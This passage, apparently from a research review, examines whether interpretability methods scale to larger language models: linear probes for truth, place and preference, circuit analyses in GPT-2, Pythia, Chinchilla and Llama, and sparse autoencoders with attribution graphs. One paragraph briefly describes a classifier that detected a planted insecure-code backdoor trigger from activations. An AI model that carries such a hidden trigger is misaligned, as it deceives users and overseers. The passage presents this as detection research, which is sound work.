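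The last row shows that causal evidence can mislead too. That probe learned to separate probable from improbable text and was poor at classifying truth in general, but its direction still changed the model's answers, perhaps because the true statements in this test were nearly always the probable ones. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief, because their statements are simple and uncontroversial.

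Work on newer models partly supports the trend. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the truth direction for affirmative statements and the one for statements in general become more consistent as models become more capable. However, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that results depend heavily on the layer. Probes trained on simple facts were almost perfect from layer 4, but they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10, a problem that disappeared in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression inside the 13B model, so a comparison between sizes could mislead if one model is probed at too early a layer.

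### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave models the names of places, people, artworks and news events, and trained linear probes to predict their coordinates or dates. They scored the probes with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The table compares their Llama-2 results with Garg's baselines, which use only the spelling of the names.

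| Property | Spelling alone | 7B | 70B | Share of remaining room, 7B | Share of remaining room, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% | 77% |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% | 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | Below floor | 4% |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46% | 58% |
| Release of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75% | 86% |
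| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21% | 54% |

The 70B model scored higher on every property, and the 13B model fell in between. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that large enough models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities, because the 70B model had its biggest relative advantage on New York. Garg's floor weakens that evidence, since borough names and street numbers could account for the whole score.

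The trend has causes besides parameter count. The Llama models did much better than the Pythia models, even though the largest Pythia is about the size of the smallest Llama. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the reason is training data, because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

They also worried that the locations might come from the probe rather than the model. If a model has a feature for each country that represents only whether a place is in it, a probe can still predict latitude by assigning each country's feature that country's average latitude and adding up the results. They therefore trained probes with a whole country or state left out. For each place left out, they measured the share of other places whose predictions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Chance is 0.5, and lower is better.

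For countries, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.170 in the 7B model when the country was left out of training, and from 0.071 to 0.164 in the 70B model. For US states left out of training, it was 0.192 in the 7B model and 0.188 in the 70B model. The probes did much better than chance and tended to put the missing places in the right relative position, but a tenfold increase in model size hardly reduced the error. Size helped more with dates, where the error for headlines from a year left out of training fell from 0.264 to 0.200.

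As evidence that models use these representations, Gurnee and Tegmark point to single neurons whose weights resembled the probes' directions and whose activity tracked location or date. They also intervened on some of these neurons. They did not show that a model reasons with the whole map, and they conjecture that such representations support a broader world model.

Later work has found simpler origins for the map. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) argues that words for nearby places or times appear together more often, and that this alone can produce maps and timelines that a linear probe can read. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reran earlier analyses with static word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on its typical neighbours. These embeddings passed controls that earlier researchers had used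 to rule out word associations as an explanation. Where language models did better, the paper distinguishes sorting places by country from ordering them within a country, because a real map needs both.

A representation can be map-like whatever its origin. But if word associations alone can produce it, a high probe score is weak evidence that the model understands distance or can plan a route.

Results on newer models are less clear. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) clustered the hidden states of GPT, Qwen and Gemma models as they responded to descriptions of locations. In models without special training, the clusters were scattered almost randomly over the map. Gurnee and Tegmark used the names of well-known places, so this result doesn't directly contradict theirs. Clustering also reflects the largest differences between activations, so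 it can miss an internal map that occupies only a few directions. Still, the scattered clusters suggest that such a map isn't a prominent part of the models' activity in every task.

### The board inside an Othello model

In Othello, players place black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and discs change colour when the opponent encloses them. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that probes with a hidden layer could recover the state of the board from the model's activations, while linear probes did poorly.

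Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. The linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6% at the best layer. On an untrained network, a linear probe reached about 35%.

The difference arises because a linear probe can add activations but can't multiply them. Let *m* be 1 for a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let *t* be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then *m* × *t*, where 1 means black, so the probe can't recover it from *m* and *t*.

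Garg's baseline supports the new labels, "mine" and "yours". The baseline, a predictor that knew who had placed each disc but ignored every later change of colour, scored about 80%. That is higher than the linear probe for black and white scored in Garg's rerun, but well below the 99% for "mine" and "yours".

Nanda and colleagues also showed that the model uses these directions. They altered a square in the activations and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it. But the board doesn't explain all of the model's predictions. Late in the game, the model often got the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because simpler rules suffice when few squares are empty.

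None of this requires a large network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer Othello model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained several language models on different amounts of game data and found that they predicted the next move well when given a lot of it. The same Othello network looked hard to read with one set of labels and easy with another, so if a probe does badly on a larger model, researchers may have chosen the wrong labels.

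### Good predictions without a coherent model

A model may not rely on its representation of a game board when it learns something new, even if researchers can decode the board from its activations. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this by training models further on small new tasks and examining how they extrapolated. One transformer had learned to predict planetary orbits very accurately. When the researchers trained it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the equations that best described them differed from one sample to another. Othello models tended to treat different boards as alike if the boards allowed the same next moves.

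The Othello result fits what Nanda and colleagues saw in late games. Training rewards legal moves, and the full board matters only as far as it helps the model find them. The tests don't establish how this changes with model size, but they show that accurate prediction, which improves reliably with scale, is poor evidence of a coherent world model.

Kumar, Clune and colleagues make a related argument in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, also from 2025. They compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly selecting the ones they liked, and the researchers trained the other in the usual way to reproduce the image. Changing one parameter in the bred network could alter a meaningful part of the picture, such as the mouth, while similar changes to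 the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it splits up what should be one concept, and entangled, because it mixes concepts that should be separate.

These networks are tiny and each draws a single image, so it is only a hypothesis that large language models have the same defect. If they do, probes could easily miss it. A model might represent truth separately for cities, numbers and translations, and a probe trained on all three could combine them into a single accurate direction. Testing the probe on a topic left out of training would expose some of this, as it did for Llama-2.

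### Preferences

Unlike truth and location, preferences have no correct answer outside the model. In *Utility Engineering*, another paper from 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred. They gave each outcome a utility, a number chosen so that the model would usually prefer the outcome with the higher number. More capable models gave fewer contradictory answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The utilities also fitted their choices better, and linear probes could predict the utilities more accurately from the activations of larger models.

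The method has weaknesses. A model forced to choose can't express indifference, so a small but consistent bias from wording or order can look like a preference. More capable models are also more consistent at many tasks, including imitating the preferences of a typical person. And because the probe's labels come from the model's own answers, a small model that answers erratically will have more noise in its fitted utilities, which no probe can predict. Suppose noise accounts for 40% of the variation in a small model's utilities and 10% in a large one's. The best possible *R*² would be 0.6 for the small model and 0.9 for the large one, even if both represented their underlying preferences equally clearly.

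A text-only baseline would help here too, since words like "dies" and "receives" may predict much of the ranking. It would also help to test whether changing an activation along the probe's direction alters what a model does when it isn't answering questions about its preferences. I think the results are reasonable evidence that capable models give more coherent answers, but much weaker evidence that they have clearer internal goals.

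### What a better score in a larger model means

Larger models have learned more facts, and that alone can raise a probe's score. Suppose a small model has learned the locations of 60% of the places in a test and a large model has learned 90%. In both, the probe predicts the learned locations perfectly and predicts the average for the rest. If learned and unlearned places are equally spread out, *R*² is 0.6 for the small model and 0.9 for the large one, even though the learned locations are equally easy to read in both. Researchers could separate how much a model has learned from how easily it can be read by testing only facts that both models can state correctly. Marks and Tegmark came close to this by choosing statements their models were very likely to understand, so their transfer results are the best evidence in this section that concepts themselves become more general with size.

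The probe also grows with the model, from 4,096 weights per prediction for Llama-2-7B to 8,192 for Llama-2-70B, so the larger model's probe can fit its training data more closely. Testing on held-out data limits this advantage but doesn't make the comparison equal.

Even a perfect probe explains very little of a model. It shows where to read one property, but not how the model computes that property or what else the activation contains. It also finds only what someone thought to label, so it would miss a concept that people have no label for, however clearly the model represented it.

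The labels used to train a classifier don't always have to be exact. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers built the classifier that detected the planted insecure-code trigger using unrelated pairs, such as "yes" and "no" in answer to whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. Those researchers think this worked because the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have revealed it. An aim that arose during ordinary training might affect the activations much less.

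## Whether circuits found in small models carry over to large ones

Researchers who look for circuits try to recover the computation that a probe leaves unexplained, and they have mostly done this in small models. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* that direct searches in models much above 8 billion parameters are still rare.

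### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Across 100,000 such sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

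GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The researchers used patching to find the heads that matter. They ran the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, which has no correct answer. They then reran the original, replacing one head's output with its value from the other sentence. If the logit difference drops, the head was carrying information used in the task. They refined this into path patching, which changes a head's output along only one route, such as directly to the model's output, to separate the head's direct effect from its effect through other heads.

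Working backwards from the output, they found an algorithm with three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before and record where. Wang and colleagues call most of these duplicate token heads or induction heads.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

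Induction heads usually continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Potter" and makes "Potter" more likely to come next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that has marked "Potter" as the token after "Harry". In the indirect-object circuit, however, induction heads mainly signal the position of the repeated name.

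The full circuit has 26 heads. To test it, Wang and colleagues fixed every head outside it at its average output over sentences with random names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference, a measure they call faithfulness. But when they disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A circuit can therefore be faithful and still leave out backup heads that the model would use.

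To look for such omissions, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the model then scores 3 and the circuit scores 0.5, for example, the model must have useful parts that the circuit lacks. Removing random sets of heads produced little difference between the two scores, but a search for the sets with the largest difference found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original score. The circuit was therefore incomplete. It also left out the neurons, although the model failed at the task when the neuron layers after the first were removed.

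Still, the circuit helped the researchers predict a mistake. They inserted "Mary had a good day" into the passage, so that both names appeared twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%.

A result like this can carry over to a larger model in three ways. The same search method may work, the larger model may use the same algorithm, or it may have heads that play the same roles. One of these can happen without the others. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, their method again found a small set of heads that directly affected the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

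### The same algorithm in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training. Besides the indirect-object task, they used three simple ones, such as matching a verb to its subject.

Patching every connection separately would have been too slow, so they used gradients to estimate all the effects at once. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) explains that this shortcut replaces thousands of runs with two forward passes and one backward pass. But *Failure by Interference* (2025) reports that such approximations did not produce reasonably faithful circuits for a task about balancing parentheses.

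For the indirect-object task, the algorithm stayed much the same in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the heads assigned to it in the algorithm, as a percentage of its dependence on all the heads that could affect it. The figure was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer.

The circuits had similar but not identical parts. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit had no duplicate token heads, while the larger models' circuits did. Heads that suppress names already in the text helped the Pythia models choose the correct name but made GPT-2 small less likely to choose it.

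Individual heads changed roles even within one model. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens of training and stopped being one at 30 billion, while the model's performance stayed stable. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found similar turnover in the induction circuits of three models with about a billion active parameters. Only about a third of the heads that appeared in either the early or the final circuit appeared in both.

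A low overlap between circuits in a small model and a large one doesn't prove that the models use different algorithms, because variants of the same task can produce different circuits even within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of 30–66% between the most important connections in such circuits.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports a higher overlap of 67–82% between circuits in Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. But its method first matches the two models' features by how similarly they activate, which could inflate the overlap, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

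Tigges and colleagues also found that circuits had more components in larger models, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. A person would therefore have more parts to examine, even though the algorithm was familiar. But all four tasks were easy enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more possible solutions, may show different trends.

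### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) chose a task that smaller models could not do. They studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions by giving the letter of an option. It was right 68% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version was right 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. There was therefore no small-model circuit to compare with Chinchilla's, so the study mainly tests whether the method for finding circuits carries over to large models.

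Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, about 36 times as many as GPT-2 small, and roughly 600 times as many parameters. If the compute for a run grows in proportion to parameters, patching every head once would take over 20,000 times as much compute as in GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues avoided much of this computation by using logit attribution. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so a single run is enough to calculate how much every component directly raises or lowers the score of each letter.

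"Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?" found that 45 components of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers, provided 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter in multiple-choice questions. Patching in all 45 from a prompt with a different correct answer recovered most of the model's performance on that answer. Logit attribution, patching and the inspection of attention patterns all worked on this large model.

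The attention patterns also suggested what some of the heads do. "Content gatherer" heads bring information about the correct option's text to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads use this information to find the matching letter and copy it to the output. Other heads favoured one fixed letter or spread their attention over all four. Lieberum and colleagues did not investigate how the model identifies the correct option, and they left most of the earlier part of the circuit unexplored.

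The researchers found it harder to establish what the correct-letter heads represent. An attention head compares a query, which represents the kind of information needed, with a key from each earlier token. It then copies information, called the value, mostly from the tokens whose keys best match the query. In the correct-letter heads, the researchers could compress the differences between queries and between keys to three dimensions without reducing performance. They guessed that these dimensions represent a position in a list, such as "second item".

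The heads appear to combine a general representation of list position with something specific to the usual letters. When random letters replaced A, B, C and D, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, although Chinchilla also did badly at the task in that format.

The two components of Chinchilla with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects when patched, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. They describe the results as noisy and at times contradictory, and the work as labour-intensive. But this doesn't show that size caused the difficulty. The circuit in GPT-2 small also had large gaps, and nobody could run the same analysis on a small Chinchilla model because it fails the task.

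### How many heads it takes to break a task

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, disputes the assumption that circuits become harder to isolate as models grow. That assumption is based partly on attribution graphs, which map how extracted features affect one another. He compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models and counted how many attention heads he had to remove, starting with the most important, to cause 80% damage to performance on a task. For factual recall, he used both the facts each model could recall and a smaller set that every model in its family could recall.

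| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Recall, model's own facts | Recall, shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest Pythia model could not do the induction task, so its entry in that column is not evidence about a circuit. The text also lists eight heads for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, while the results table lists one.

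Venkatesh attributes the difference between the families to the type of attention. In Pythia, each head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share keys and values. In Qwen2.5-7B, 28 query heads in each layer share four sets of keys and values, so removing one set disrupts seven heads.

This makes the counts hard to compare. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) counts each query head in a Qwen model separately. If each of Venkatesh's removals disables a whole shared set, six removals could affect up to 42 query heads in Qwen2.5-7B and 36 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The corresponding Pythia models needed 28 and 22 removals, so Qwen's apparent advantage on induction would disappear.

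In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both identifying indirect objects and recalling facts was in layer 0, the first layer. Every later layer depends on that layer's output, so removing a head there may damage the model in general without revealing how it performs either task.

Venkatesh's controls don't rule this out. Removing a randomly chosen head from a middle layer did no harm, but that isn't a fair comparison for removing one from layer 0. A better test would remove other heads from layer 0 and check whether the damaged model can still write ordinary text. After losing its top head, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, instead of rating them about equally likely, which is some evidence against a complete breakdown. But its accuracy on facts fell to 1.7% when Venkatesh removed all of layer 0, and he reports the same figure for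 removing just one shared set of keys and values.

Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in training data, training method and how they divide text into tokens. For factual recall, he also used different prompt formats. The type of attention can vary within a family too. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) describes Qwen3-VL models in which two query heads share each set of keys and values at 2 billion parameters, and eight do at 32 billion. To isolate the effect of this sharing, researchers would need to train models that differ only in whether heads share keys and values.

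The comparison within each family is more reliable, and it shows no consistent effect of size. For induction, the number of heads rises from 22 to 28 between the two larger Pythia models, but their share of all heads falls from 5.7% to 2.7%. For factual recall, the result depends on which facts are tested. Pythia-6.9B needs 93 removals on the shared facts, more than Pythia-1.4B. On its own larger set of facts, it needs only 4, where the smaller model needs 36.

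The number of removals needed to disrupt a task also doesn't measure the circuit's size, since backup heads can keep the task going. Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), counts heads that show a strong induction pattern and finds only 3 to 11 in models from GPT-2 small to about a billion active parameters, with three in Pythia-1B. Further training can also change a circuit's size. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduced the number of heads needed for a copying task in GPT-2 from 61 to 9.

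Models can share an algorithm even if their type of attention affects how many heads carry out a task. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "1 + 1 = 3", and the model has to continue the pattern. The circuit found in Gemma-2 9B recurred with small variations in Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama-2 7B. Llama-2 7B gives each head its own keys and values, while the other three models share them between heads.

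### Circuits in models above 30 billion parameters

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of an algorithm in a large model. They gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two characters fill containers with drinks, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. They propose that the model first finds a pointer to the answer, such as "the second drink", and then looks back in the story to retrieve the word.

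To test this, they patched the last token's activations between two stories. In the first, Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee. In the second, Carla goes first and pours tea. Patching from the second story into the first after layer 56 changed the answer about Carla's drink from "coffee" to "tea", because the model had already retrieved the word. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which is not Carla's drink in either story. At that stage, the activations contained a pointer to the first drink, and the model followed it in the first story, where that drink was beer.

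Wang and colleagues had seen something similar in GPT-2 small, where attention heads passed on the position of a repeated name. Both models therefore refer to information by its location, although one is about 600 times larger than the other. Prakash and colleagues also studied Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B and consider the lookback a widespread mechanism. They tested it mainly on short, artificial stories that the models answered questions about correctly.

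Other studies of large models provide more evidence about the search method and the parts it finds. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) patched individual heads in six models that process images and text. A few heads accounted for most of the effect on answers about relations, even in the largest model, InternVL3-38B. Removing the strongest head's contribution cut the odds of the relational answer by about a third in the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 and by about three quarters in the 38-billion-parameter one. But these heads were at different relative depths, and each model had only 30 trials. The larger model may also have had a stronger initial preference.

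A component found in one model may be absent from another. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) looked for attention heads that attend to a hint about which answer to choose, and found none that met its criterion in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* searched for heads separately at each size of Qwen3-VL instead of assuming they would carry over. The 32-billion-parameter model has 4,096 heads, compared with 448 in the smallest, and needed two processors. The researchers left out the language tasks at that size.

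Finding circuits in larger models would take less computation if circuits from smaller models could show where to look. Shao and colleagues trained a mapping that uses the importance of components in a smaller model to predict the importance of components in a larger one. They then measured how much of the larger model's original behaviour returned as they kept more of its components, starting with those the mapping ranked highest. From Llama-3 1B to 3B, the mapping scored 0.44 on average on tasks it had not seen in training, compared with 0.25 for random mappings and 0.38 for a direct search of the larger model.

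The small model can be a useful guide to circuits in the larger one, at least when searching the larger model directly is itself imperfect. Matching components by depth alone did no better than chance, so the learned mapping between the two models' components captured more than rough location. But its predictions became less accurate as the size gap grew, and they were much worse for Qwen2.5. Training the mapping also requires running the larger model on many tasks, so the savings in computation come from reusing the mapping.

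Mixture-of-experts models add another complication because a router decides which experts process each token. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) suppressed one attention head in a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, and the average probability that the router gave to its top four experts fell by 54%. Removing a head may therefore do some of its damage by sending tokens to the wrong experts. Xu's companion paper studied OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, and found an induction circuit of four heads, about as many as in ordinary models. But induction is a simple task, and OLMoE uses only about a billion of its parameters for each token.

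## The part of a large network's computation that stays unexplained

A circuit covers one task, and even the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small leave out parts that the model uses. To measure what an explanation misses on ordinary text, researchers usually use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because an SAE's reconstruction can replace the real activations.

One measure is the share of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. If *x* is an activation, *x̂* its reconstruction and *x̄* the average activation, then

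unexplained share = average of |*x* − *x̂*|² / average of |*x* − *x̄*|²

If the average squared distance of activations is 10 from their mean and 3 from their reconstructions, the unexplained share is 30%.

But a small error in an important direction can harm the model's predictions more than a large error in an unimportant one. Researchers therefore also run the model with the reconstruction in place of the real activations and record how much its loss (the average error in predicting the next token) rises. They often compare this rise with the one caused by setting the activations to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. By this measure, it preserved 98.2% of the model's performance.

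Setting a model's activations to zero damages it so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues instead estimated how much training compute a model would need to match the loss of GPT-4 running with the reconstruction in place, and got 10% of what GPT-4 had used. A reconstruction can score well on the first measure and still give this result because loss falls very slowly with compute. If loss fell as compute to the power −0.05, for example, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss only 12% higher.

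Even the 10% figure overstates how much of GPT-4's computation has been explained, because the SAE replaced the activations at only one layer, five sixths of the way through the model, and the other layers ran as usual. An SAE can also reconstruct activations well using features that people can't interpret, and Gao and colleagues say that many of the features, especially in GPT-4, did not yet have a single clear meaning. In GPT-2 small, they also replaced each feature's value with a prediction from a simple rule about the preceding tokens. This explained more of the model than a weak baseline, a list of which token tends to follow which.

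### How the dictionary must grow with the model

Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on smaller models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 features active per token, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. Because the models belong to one family, this is unusually direct evidence that coverage gets harder with scale. However, part of the effect may come from the fixed limit of 32 if larger models have more features active at once.

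For GPT-4 itself, they fitted a formula to the error. With *n* features in the dictionary and a fixed number active per token, it has the form

unexplained share = *A* × *n*^(−*b*) + floor

With 32 active features, the coefficients give a *b* of about 0.16 and a floor of about 20% unexplained variance. A dictionary of 16 million features would leave about 30% unexplained, 10 points above the floor. Halving that gap would take about 70 times as many features, or more than a billion. The number of training tokens needed also rose with dictionary size, roughly as *n*^0.65. If the compute per token is proportional to dictionary size, training the larger SAE would take over a thousand times as much compute.

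Allowing 128 active features lowers the floor only to about 18%, but halving the rest then takes about 23 times as many features instead of 70 times. It also gives a person four times as many features to read for each token. These calculations extend the formula far beyond the dictionaries that Gao and colleagues trained, so they indicate the size of the problem but are not forecasts.

### Errors that a larger dictionary does not remove

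The floor suggests that missing features don't account for all of the error. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) trained a linear map to predict an SAE's error from the original activation, using two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The map could often predict about half of the error, although the figure ranged from 15% to 72%. The size of the error was easier to predict, with over 90% of its variation predictable in many cases.

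If an SAE failed to learn a feature, the resulting error would be predictable from the activation. Suppose an activation has two entries, one for dogs and one for French, and the SAE has learned only the dog feature. For a French text about dogs with the activation (1, 2), the error is (0, 2). A linear map that keeps the second entry and sets the first to zero predicts this error exactly for every text.

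The remaining, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew in the middle layers of both Gemma models, provided that the number of active features stayed the same. For example, if an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and half of that is linearly predictable, the nonlinear part is 15%. It would still be about 15% if a much larger dictionary reduced the total to 20%. In other layers, the nonlinear error seemed to shrink somewhat, but there were few SAEs to compare.

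Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each kind of error to test whether the two contain different things. The differences were modest. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its features scored about five points lower on interpretability. More worryingly, both kinds of error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't just noise with no effect on the model's output.

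A better method of choosing which features are active reduced the total error slightly but hardly changed the nonlinear part. SAEs trained on earlier parts of the model predicted up to about 10% of the total error. Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs need to improve in ways other than size. Their experiments varied the size of the dictionary but not the size of the model being studied, so they don't show whether the nonlinear part grows as models get larger.

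### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

Reconstruction shows how much is missing at one layer, but an explanation also has to connect the layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this with attribution graphs, which map how features affect one another as a model responds to a particular prompt.

"Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models" describes a replacement model in which the features of a cross-layer transcoder take the place of the neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the neuron output of that layer and every later one. The test used prompts that an 18-layer language model completed correctly but without great confidence. With 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's half the time.

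For a single prompt, they then fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) at their values in the original model and add error nodes, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce. The output now matches the original model's exactly, but only because of the error nodes. An error node has no interpretation and no inputs, so any path that leads back to one stops there.

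With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum:

input to *t* = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + … + contributions from errors

Here *a*₁ is the activation of an earlier feature and *w*₁ is the strength of its connection to *t*. If a "Texas" feature receives an input of 3 from a "Dallas" feature, 1 from a "state" feature and 1 from an error node, features account for 80% of its input.

The unexplained share grows with each step along a path. If features account for 80% of the input at every step, they account for 64% after two steps and 41% after four. In one representative graph from the 18-layer model, features accounted for about 80% of the important inputs, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. Cross-layer transcoders help by shortening the paths. When Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer instead, features still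 accounted for 78% of the important inputs, but only 37% of the influence could be traced back to the prompt.

A full graph can have millions of connections, so researchers keep only the most influential parts. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, the cuts had the following effect:

| Nodes kept | Share of important inputs accounted for |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

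A person can read 27 nodes much more easily than 236, but the 27 nodes leave 42% unexplained, compared with 13% for the 236.

Fixing the attention patterns also prevents the graph from showing why the model attended to one token and not another. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on option B but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues report that this problem made their graphs essentially useless in many cases. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though a model's behavior may depend on a feature having been suppressed.

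Errors are more common on some prompts than on others. When Haiku was given a request for malware in scrambled text, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled part were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had made the model refuse. The transcoder had probably learned little from text like this. Average coverage on ordinary text may therefore be a poor predictor of coverage on the unusual inputs that matter most for safety.

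A graph can also be wrong about the parts it does cover, since the replacement model may reach the same output through different computations. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in the original and replacement models and compared the effects. The effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers, and they diverged slightly more with larger dictionaries.

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that even then the findings captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is a judgement by the people who built the method, on prompts they chose, so it doesn't measure how much of Haiku's computation the graphs explain.

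Some of these gaps have since narrowed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns by the features that interact to produce them and adds this information to the graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open-weight models, and Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs, describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. Explaining attention doesn't remove the error nodes from the graphs.

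### The long tail of rare mechanisms

Even perfect tools might leave much of a network's computation unexplained if the network has a great many mechanisms that it rarely uses. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, give a way to calculate how much. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate units, called quanta, which are each either learned or not. One might retrieve a fact, and another might continue a numbered list. In this model, networks learn the most useful quanta first, and larger networks learn more quanta.

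The model's third assumption is that the use of quanta follows a power law. If *k* is a mechanism's rank, from most to least used, the chance that a given prediction depends on it is

*p*(*k*) = *k*^(−(*α*+1)) / *ζ*(*α*+1)

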